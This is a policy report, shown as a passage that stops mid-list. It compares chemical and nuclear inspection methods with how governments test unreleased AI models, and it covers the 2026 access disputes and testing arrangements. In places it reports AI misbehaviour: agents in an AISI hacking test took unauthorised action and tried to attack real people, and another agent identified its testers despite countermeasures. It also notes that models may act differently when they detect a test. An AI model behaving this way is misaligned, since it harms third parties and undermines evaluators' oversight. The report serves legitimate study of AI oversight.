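A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. Their report must describe how much access and cooperation they received. The same rule would be useful for reports on AI models.

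Negotiators wrote these rules for challenge inspections, which any member country can request at any site in another member country if it suspects a violation. No country had yet requested one, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). But companies use the same methods in routine inspections, and Britain receives about ten of those a year.

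The American equivalent, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, suggests blacking out unrelated information in records and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. These measures can often hide a company's process settings, but not the quantities of chemicals it handles. If it bought 50 tonnes of a listed chemical, used 40 and lost 2 as waste, the inspectors will expect to find 8 tonnes in storage. They also look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals, and they visit laboratories, warehouses and disused plants. Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors' hard drives have been wiped and that they are taking no documents without the company's consent.

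The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. If the inspectors can't see enough to rule out a violation, they can record an "uncertainty". They very rarely do, but an uncertainty suggests to all the other members that the country isn't complying. In Britain, the company can also face prosecution for not allowing enough access.

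### Chemical analysis that reports only listed substances

Inspectors occasionally take samples, and a full chemical analysis could reveal a company's recipe. The convention therefore allows the host to limit the analysis to checking whether the sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products.

The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph, which separates the mixture so that its components come out one at a time, with a mass spectrometer, which records a characteristic pattern for each component. Software then searches a database for each pattern. Normally the analyst can also search large commercial libraries that cover all kinds of substances. In restricted mode, the analyst can search only the OPCW's own database, which held data on more than 5,000 compounds in about 2014.

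In 1996, before the first inspections, *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* described unfinished American work on software that would record relevant chemicals and suppress the rest. The OPCW's preparatory commission had already required its equipment to do this.

At an ordinary factory, the plant's own staff take the samples while inspectors watch. The inspectors usually want to confirm that there are no undeclared listed chemicals (Forman and Gregg, *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, slides, 2014). By July 2014, the OPCW had carried out 68 sampling missions at plants that handle chemicals in the second of the convention's three risk categories. The slides don't include the number of missions that used restricted mode.

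Restricted mode makes the analysis less reliable. The OPCW laboratory warns in a poster that the mode may prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. A listed chemical may also be missing from the database, and impurities can cause false alarms that could start a diplomatic dispute. An analyst who sees the full results is more likely to recognise such a mistake.

### The information barrier

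Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect than chemical plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed countries from helping others acquire the weapons, so even a host that trusted its inspectors could not show them a warhead's design. According to Princeton University, past inspectors have counted missile silos and submarines instead, without verifying that the warheads were dismantled.

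From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way to check plutonium from weapons programmes. They called this the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an information barrier, a closed measuring device that shows the inspector only an agreed result. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how it was meant to work:

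1. The host puts a sealed container into a shielded enclosure with two instruments. One counts neutrons and the other measures the energies of gamma rays.
2. Shielded cables carry the signals to simple computers in a closed cabinet. These have no hard drives and keep the secret data only in memory that goes blank without power.
3. The computers work out whether the container holds plutonium, how much there is, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
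4. The device compares the results with agreed limits. The ratio must be below 0.1, which is typical of weapons plutonium, and the mass must be above a set minimum.
5. A one-way connection sends only a yes or no to the display outside.

If a container holds 3 kilograms of plutonium and the agreed minimum is 2, the inspector learns only that the mass is over 2 kilograms. The parties have to fix the minimum in advance, because an inspector who could keep changing it and measuring again would need only ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the mass down to one of 1,024 equal ranges.

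If anyone opens the device during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data. The device also has an open mode, in which inspectors can measure unclassified samples and see all the data. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so it should work the same way in both.

Britain and Norway began developing a simpler device together in 2007. It has a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit, which shows a green or red light and then deletes its data. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) reports a 2009 test of two prototypes in a mock dismantlement of a nuclear bomb, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed country and Britain the inspector.

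### Two sides that distrust the same device

The host worries that the device will leak secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter or a memory chip that the inspector takes home. The inspector worries that the green light is false, because the host controls the building and the object and often supplies the equipment. The host could hide a switch in the device that turns the light green for any container.

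Inspectors normally use a detailed display to judge whether an instrument is working, but such a display could reveal secrets. The builders of two American prototypes spent a lot of time on intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when they had no diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested adding another one-way connection through which only the host could read error codes.

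Inspectors also lack a trusted sample to test their instrument on. They would check an ordinary instrument by measuring an object whose contents they had verified themselves, but they can't verify a secret object. They can instead use unclassified plutonium, which may be quite unlike the real items, or a tool that imitates the electrical pulses from a detector.

Joint design helps because both sides know what every part is for. The British and Norwegian teams used standard electronic components, which makes unauthorised changes easier to spot. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check.

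The inspector can also choose at random between supposedly identical parts. In the British-Norwegian design, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module before a measurement and then examine the one that was removed. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a module, and the inspector picks one for the device and takes the other nine away to examine. If the host has tampered with one copy, it has a 10% chance of ending up in the device and a 90% chance of being among those the inspector examines. Tampering with more copies raises the chance that a bad one goes into the device, but also gives the inspector more bad ones to find. This works only if the examination can detect the tampering. The host may also keep the module that processed the secret data after a measurement, so the inspector can't examine the most important part.

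An exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010 showed how secrecy can undermine a good measuring device. The British hosts wouldn't explain how the container was built, so the Norwegian inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts could fake the measurement. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015), the inspectors were left without a suitable inspection plan.

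No treaty has put either device into use. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 because American and Russian political support had faded, although its working group had found no technical obstacle, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, later said that nobody had yet solved the problem of proving that the instruments were genuine, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. Scientists completed a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009. The British-Norwegian device measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, but the two governments still called it a research tool in 2015.

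### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

The three checks in the Trilateral Initiative can't show that an object is a warhead, because any large enough piece of weapons plutonium would pass. Comparing the object with a known warhead would be more convincing, but the negotiators avoided this because it would have involved more secrets and the IAEA would have had to confirm that the known warhead was genuine.

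*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to make the comparison. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their version physically hides the secret before anyone measures it, so inspectors don't have to rely on a device that measures the secret and then conceals it.

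Suppose a beam of neutrons passes through a genuine warhead and a detector behind it counts 370. That number is secret because it depends on the warhead's materials and shape. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds 630 counts. The genuine warhead then adds 370, and the detector reads 1,000. The inspector knew in advance that a genuine warhead would produce this total, so the reading reveals nothing about the 370. An altered object that lets through only 300 neutrons gives a reading of 930.

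The host could cheat by preloading 700 counts into the detector used on the altered object, so that the detector also reads 1,000. To prevent this, the host must supply two preloaded detectors, and the inspector randomly picks which one to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the object under inspection. The table shows what happens if the host preloads one detector correctly and the other to hide the alteration.

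| Inspector's choice | Reference warhead (370) | Altered object (300) |
|---|---|---|
| 630 for the reference, 700 for the object | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 for the reference, 630 for the object | 1,070 | 930 |

The host has a 50% chance of cheating undetected once, but only about a 3% chance five times in a row. If the host preloads both detectors with 700, the reference warhead gives a reading of 1,070 every time.

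Neutron counts vary at random. When the expected count is 1,000, the typical variation is its square root, about 32, so a genuine warhead would give a count of 930 or less about 1.4% of the time. If the parties measure four times as long, the gap between the expected counts for genuine and altered objects grows from 70 to 280, while the typical variation doubles to about 63.

The variation between readings must not reveal the secret either. If the host preloaded exactly 630 counts every time, only the 370 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 19. An inspector who saw many readings could work out the 370 from that variation. The preload therefore has to vary at random too, which brings the total variation back to 32.

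In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and colleagues later tested the idea using a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics that either side could tamper with. They placed seven detectors behind the cubes and compared the original pattern with an identical one and four altered ones. The identical pattern passed without revealing its design, and the method could detect significant alterations.

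For a real inspection, Philippe and colleagues consider a group of ten objects, including the reference. If the host replaced the other nine with fakes and a mismatched detector had a 10% chance of missing a fake, the swap would go undetected 19% of the time. Repeated tests would lower that figure.

The experiment sent neutrons of one energy from one direction and used no nuclear material. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposed using slower neutrons, which could distinguish materials such as uranium, but tested this only in computer simulations. Both methods need a reference warhead that the inspectors trust is real. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose one from a missile in active service, because a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

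### Which parts of an AI test have a yes-or-no answer

A warhead inspector asks one question that both sides have agreed on, and can compare the object with a limit or a reference warhead. Testers of an unreleased model want to find out what it can do, including things nobody has thought to ask about. They also have no reference model, because developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

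Inspectors can also look for plutonium instead of assessing how well a warhead would explode. The weapon needs plutonium, which gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. A model's weights have no known ingredient like this, so testers have to rely on the model's behaviour, which may change if it detects a test.

Some parts of testing can still become fixed questions.

| Question | What the parties must agree on first | What the answer can miss |
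|---|---|---|
| Is the public model the one that the testers examined? | The fingerprint of the tested weights | A changed system prompt or filter |
| Does the model solve over 30% of a set of hacking tasks? | The tasks, tools, settings and number of attempts | What it could do with better elicitation |
| Does it refuse every request on a list of dangerous ones? | The requests and the scoring rule | The same request in other words |
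| Did its training data include any document on a list? | The documents and what counts as a match | Similar documents that nobody listed |

The first question is most like a warhead comparison because the tested model serves as the reference. Comparing fingerprints doesn't reveal the weights, and zero-knowledge proofs about AI models might allow more complicated comparisons.

A test for the hacking question could work like restricted-mode chemical analysis. The developer would run the model, and software that both sides had checked would score the answers, report only whether the model passed 30%, and delete the answers. The partner government would then have no dangerous answers to protect and no material for distillation. The developer and the government would have the same reasons to distrust the scoring software as the two sides in a warhead inspection have to distrust their equipment,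 so they would have to design it together.

A result above 30% would be good evidence of the ability, but a lower result could come from weak elicitation or a faulty test, and the partner government would have no transcripts to check. Something like the error codes that Langner and colleagues suggested could partly solve this. The software could count refusals, timeouts and missing files, and report the totals without showing any of the text.

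For the open-ended part of testing, managed access is a better precedent than a device with two lights. A developer could hide its model's architecture but let testers read selected internal values, or it could retrain the model for the testers instead of letting them do it themselves. The testers would report what they couldn't examine, and could record an "uncertainty" if they were able to examine too little. At a chemical plant, that finding has consequences because a treaty binds the country and national law binds the company. But a developer that grants access voluntarily could accept the bad report or stop cooperating.

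## What access to unreleased models have governments obtained?

Governments have mostly tested unreleased AI models with the developers' consent. American and British institutes have tested models under voluntary arrangements since 2024. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months to test a model that Anthropic had already given to selected partners. In 2026, the American government twice kept foreign testers from accessing American models, first with a legal order and then with a request.

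### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026, the American institute CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, NIST, said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST didn't name the earlier partners, but *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024.

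The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them again after release and do research with the developers. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had often given it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the tests. They also give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

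CAISI can also test in classified environments, so American testers could use secret test material without showing it to anyone who lacks clearance.

It is unclear how the models get into those environments. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so either the developer runs the model inside one or the government holds a copy of the weights. NIST's statement that developers "provide CAISI with models" is consistent with either arrangement, and also with ordinary queries to the developer's servers. Anthropic promised in June to set aside computing power for government tests and to have its own staff work alongside the testers, which suggests that it expected to run the model itself in at least some of those tests.

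NIST didn't list the 40 evaluations or the models involved. The taskforce hasn't disclosed which tests it intends to use either, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. CAISI's published comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine public benchmarks and one internal test of translating programs between programming languages. Readers can infer little from those tests about how CAISI examines a model with reduced safeguards in a classified setting.

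### A voluntary framework with secret terms

President Trump added a second route to early access on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework that works roughly as follows:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above a threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
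2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described them as coming before public release. If trusted partners then have the model for six weeks, the government will have had it for more than ten weeks when the public gets it. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

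The order requires government access to come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use and safeguards against dishonest insiders. These measures closely match developers' fears about leaks. The order leaves the details to the framework and says this section can't be used to create a mandatory licence. It doesn't define a trusted partner, so a foreign government can't tell from the text whether it could become one.

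Outsiders have learned little about the framework since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the framework's secrecy, according to a 3 September report (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the nonprofit, found that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

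CAISI's findings have also become harder to obtain. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd also relied on press reports when he raised the matter with two White House officials in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

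The pause had at least one exception, the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came out in July. By November, however, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

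This makes it harder for partner governments to rely on CAISI's test reports. They would have to receive the reports confidentially, and CAISI might need White House permission to send them.

### What Britain's institute has tested

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two such models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results.

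AISI also helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before Anthropic released it in June 2026, as did the American government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. Together they spent thousands of hours on the tests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

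For those tests, AISI was probably sending queries to servers that Anthropic controlled. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that act as filters, and a tester needs the whole system running as customers will use it to find out whether a trick gets past them. AISI might have had a different arrangement for tests of what the model can do without its safeguards.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

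Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public and limited Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied to people in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

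The letter didn't explain the danger in detail. A Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials were worried users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

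Anthropic responded that weaker models could find the same flaws. It said every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the order did little to keep hacking skills from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it badly wanted its products back on sale.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This cleared the model for over 100 American institutions, according to 9to5Mac. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

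By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also promised the American government broader early access to future models and their safeguards than it had before the dispute.

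The table shows who could use the two models that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
| 26 June | Nobody outside the company | Over 100 approved American institutions |
| July | The public | Approved American organisations and, for testing, AISI |
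| 10 September | The public | A limited number of approved partners, including ENISA |

Anthropic had given an older version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, including the American government, and some of them kept access despite the order. Among them were the American companies Dragos and Cisco, while ENISA lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

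OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to a limited release. It had begun showing the government what its next model could do before the action against Anthropic. In late June, the administration asked it to restrict the launch (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

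### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

Lawyers disputed whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. The department controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public notice. It has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, but the reach of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

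American rules treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter applied this principle to the two models and cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other requires a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

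Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a user who gets an answer from Fable 5 has received any technology. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

The bureau had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau didn't have that power. The provision on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreign citizens except lawful residents.

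The department's best reply is probably that access might amount to releasing the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, which companies distribute in a form that only machines can easily read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from that form, but the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States doesn't cover software distributed that way.

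The comparison is imperfect because a distiller doesn't need to reconstruct anything. But distillation takes many exchanges, so it is a weak reason to treat a single answer as an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. But the letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any such item.

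Lawfare was more sympathetic and found at least a plausible legal framework for the order. The export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not done a review and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to cancel the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later without settling what the law allows.

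The answer matters to partner governments because the letter's definition of a foreign person includes organisations not incorporated in the United States, which would cover AISI and ENISA. If the department is right, it can require a licence each time one of them wants to query an American model. If its critics are right, it may need a new law to stop the queries, but it could still block a transfer of weights much more easily, since even Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

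### The September request and its reversal

AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, soon after the controls ended. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations but not to AISI. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Both developers declined to comment.

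A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, Britain's AISI was still able to test Fable 5's safeguards early enough to report problems before its release in June, although American testers may have had the model first.

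The request affected some models more than others. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without AISI's usual tests (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could still use the public versions of those models once they were on sale, but it couldn't do the same with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic didn't sell it to the public.

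On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives or the two companies, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI then tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November, which is good evidence that the reversal was real.

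The episode lasted only a few weeks, but AISI usually has only a few weeks with a model before its release, so a short interruption can use up all of that time. The reversal allowed developers to cooperate if they wanted to, but it gave AISI no right to access future models.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA waited longer than AISI. On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had received access to Mythos 5 after "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and was testing it. By then, the EU had been negotiating for months over the model, which selected partners had used since June. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

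The different treatment of the two agencies is hard to explain from the public record. AISI had a long relationship with Anthropic, had a team that specialised in testing models, and didn't regulate the company. The American government may also have influenced the order in which partners got access, since Anthropic said after the controls ended that it was still coordinating with the government on international Glasswing partners.

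Regnier's description suggests that ENISA got access by negotiation. The legal powers to evaluate models belong to the Commission and its AI Office. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A cybersecurity agency looking for flaws in European networks may seem less threatening because it can't fine the developer for what it finds.

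### Who should see a new model first?

The US government's argument for getting access first is easiest to accept for models with strong hacking skills, such as Mythos Preview, which found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A month's head start gives officials time to fix flaws before potential attackers get the model. The June order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

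But American and British agencies use much of the same software. When a software maker fixes a flaw that CAISI or the NSA has found, the fix normally protects users in both countries. Letting AISI test at the same time would delay fixes only if the British leaked the model or its findings, or used the flaws to attack others. It might speed fixes up, since AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and could find problems that the Americans missed. The argument therefore supports a short head start for the American agencies better than a ban on British testing until release.

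Partner governments have to deal with a new model whether or not they have tested it. American developers usually launch their products in many countries at once, so attackers may use a new model against British banks and European hospitals on the same day they use it against American ones. A few weeks of testing before release would let partner governments issue warnings or ask for stronger safeguards while the developer could still easily change them.

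RUSI objects mainly to the secrecy of the American process. The EU's powers to evaluate models come from a published law, while the American threshold is classified, so outsiders can't see the criteria. The think tank also warns that restrictions like the June order will push allies to develop their own models and other countries to use open ones, many of them Chinese. But it cautions against overvaluing pre-release access, because tests before release can't show on their own how a model will perform in real operations.

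Developers have security reasons to limit the number of testers, since each additional government can leak secrets. Most of their public complaints, however, are about unpredictable governments. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that applying the standard behind the June order to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

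Developers can in theory refuse a voluntary request, but RUSI points out that being a trusted partner of the American government can help a company win contracts, and that a company in dispute with the government has little leverage. In September, the White House asked Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, to withhold models from AISI. Anthropic appears to have agreed, though no published law required it to.

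### When access ends

If the FDA stops sharing documents with European regulators, the regulators can usually keep using the reports they already have. AISI and ENISA were worse off when they lost access to a model, because they couldn't repeat a suspicious result, finish a test or try a better prompt. Test results for an old version may also be a poor guide to its successor, so a government that can't test one model can't easily use its results from earlier models instead.

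A legal right to access would not guarantee that a government could test a model. The EU can require an American developer to open a model for evaluation, but the United States might forbid this under its export-control law. The developer would then have to break one law or the other. If it obeyed the American law, the European Commission could punish it, but the Commission's testers still couldn't run the model.

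Only a copy of the weights would protect a partner government from losing access in this way, but the developer and the home government have a strong reason to refuse, because they couldn't take the copy back.

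## Which technical arrangements let a tester examine a model without obtaining it?

A partner government is unlikely to get a copy of the model's weights to keep, so its testers need another way to use the model. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the questions | Who can see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface on the developer's servers | The developer | Tester and developer | Tester and developer |
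| Testers on the developer's premises | The developer | Tester and developer | Tester and developer, though testers may have to leave them behind |
| Sealed copy in a government building | The government, for the length of the test | Tester only | Tester only |
| Approved analyses of the model's internals | The developer | Tester and developer | Tester and developer, but the tester gets only the agreed results |
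| Secure enclave | The developer, which sends an encrypted copy into the enclave | Tester only | Whoever the two sides have agreed on |

### An interface on the developer's servers

The simplest arrangement is for testers to query the model over the internet. The developer gives each tester a named account, so it can cancel one stolen key without stopping the whole test. It also records the queries and limits their number. Charnock and colleagues list further safeguards that other industries use with auditors, such as accounts that switch off automatically and access limited to what each person's role requires.

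The government needs little equipment of its own for this, because the developer supplies the computing power and a good deal of staff time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company had daily contact and frequent technical discussions with the American and British institutes during critical phases of their testing.

The government's main problem is that the developer can read its test questions. A developer can promise to keep no logs, but the tester has no way to check. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, add that questions could end up in later training data even if everyone intends to keep the promise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure testing concentrate on protecting the model's owner and leave the evaluator's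 secrets exposed.

Tests of AI agents can expose even more of the tester's information to the developer. An agent can run commands on the tester's own practice computer, but if the developer hosts the model, everything the model reads there passes through the developer's servers. In a test that the AI Security Institute described in April 2026, an agent inside one of its closed test environments identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. It also inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A government therefore has to remove anything it doesn't want the developer to see from its practice computers, as carefully as it words its questions.

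Testers also can't tell from the text they receive which model wrote it. The developer could send their queries to an older or more cautious version, by mistake or on purpose.

### Testers on the developer's premises

Testers can instead travel to the developer and use the model in a guarded room, which removes the remote connection a hacker might break into. Charnock and colleagues mention escorts, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only a few members of an auditing team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

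*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* prefers on-site testing to every remote method because the developer keeps full control of the weights and the training data, but it judged in 2025 that on-site testing wasn't yet feasible as a general system. No international body has the authority to inspect AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and governments may suspect foreign visitors of espionage. The paper recommends voluntary visits in the meantime.

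The questions are hardly safer than they would be online, since testers have to enter them into the developer's computers. A government's choice of visitors may also let the developer guess what it is worried about, for example if it sends two virologists and a specialist in power grids.

Visits also take a lot of staff time. A team of five spends 50 person-days on a ten-day test, and the developer has to provide a room and escorts. Visiting testers are also still subject to restrictions imposed by the developer's home government. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreigners inside the United States, so British testers in Anthropic's offices would have lost access with everyone else.

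### A sealed copy in a government building

With a sealed copy, the developer delivers the model's weights on an encrypted drive, and the government runs them in a secure building with no outside connection. The developer sees neither the test questions nor the model's answers, so the testers can use classified material.

Developers have been reluctant to give outside evaluators a model's unprotected weights so that the evaluators can keep their test questions secret. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which this has happened with a frontier model. Some evaluators do get the weights for other important tests, but they tend to have close ties to the developer or be its employees.

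The government also needs a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the one terabyte of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would take 13 of them. The developer would have to supply the software that runs the model, and that software may also be secret. If it failed, the developer's engineers would have to fix it without seeing the government's logs.

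Isolation makes some tests safer but less realistic. In July 2026, the UK institute ran one hacking task 122 times with several models, all with access to the open internet. Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during the test. Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of the runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents couldn't have reached anyone from a sealed building, but the institute had given them internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that does badly without it might do better in a real attack.

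The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. About two months later it resumed most testing, but restricted internet access more tightly and monitored the agents as they worked (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A partner government could therefore use a tightly restricted internet connection for some tasks, although the building would then no longer be fully sealed.

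The developer's main risk is that someone copies the weights. To reduce that risk, the developer could keep part of the decryption key, so that the machines start only when its representative is present. Both sides could also watch the drives being destroyed at the end. This would account for the drives the developer delivered, but it wouldn't prove that nobody had made another copy.

A sealed copy also becomes outdated if the developer is still training the model. To test the newer version, the government would need another copy.

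### Analyses of internals that never leave the developer

With de facto white-box access, testers write an analysis, the developer's computers run it on the real model, and the testers receive only the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* names two existing tools: the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs researchers' experiments on large models, and NNsight, software for writing such experiments.

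Suppose testers want to know whether a model suspects that it is in a test. They could proceed as follows:

1. They send the developer 200 texts that are obviously tests and 200 that are ordinary work.
2. The developer's computers feed these to the model and record its internal values at one layer.
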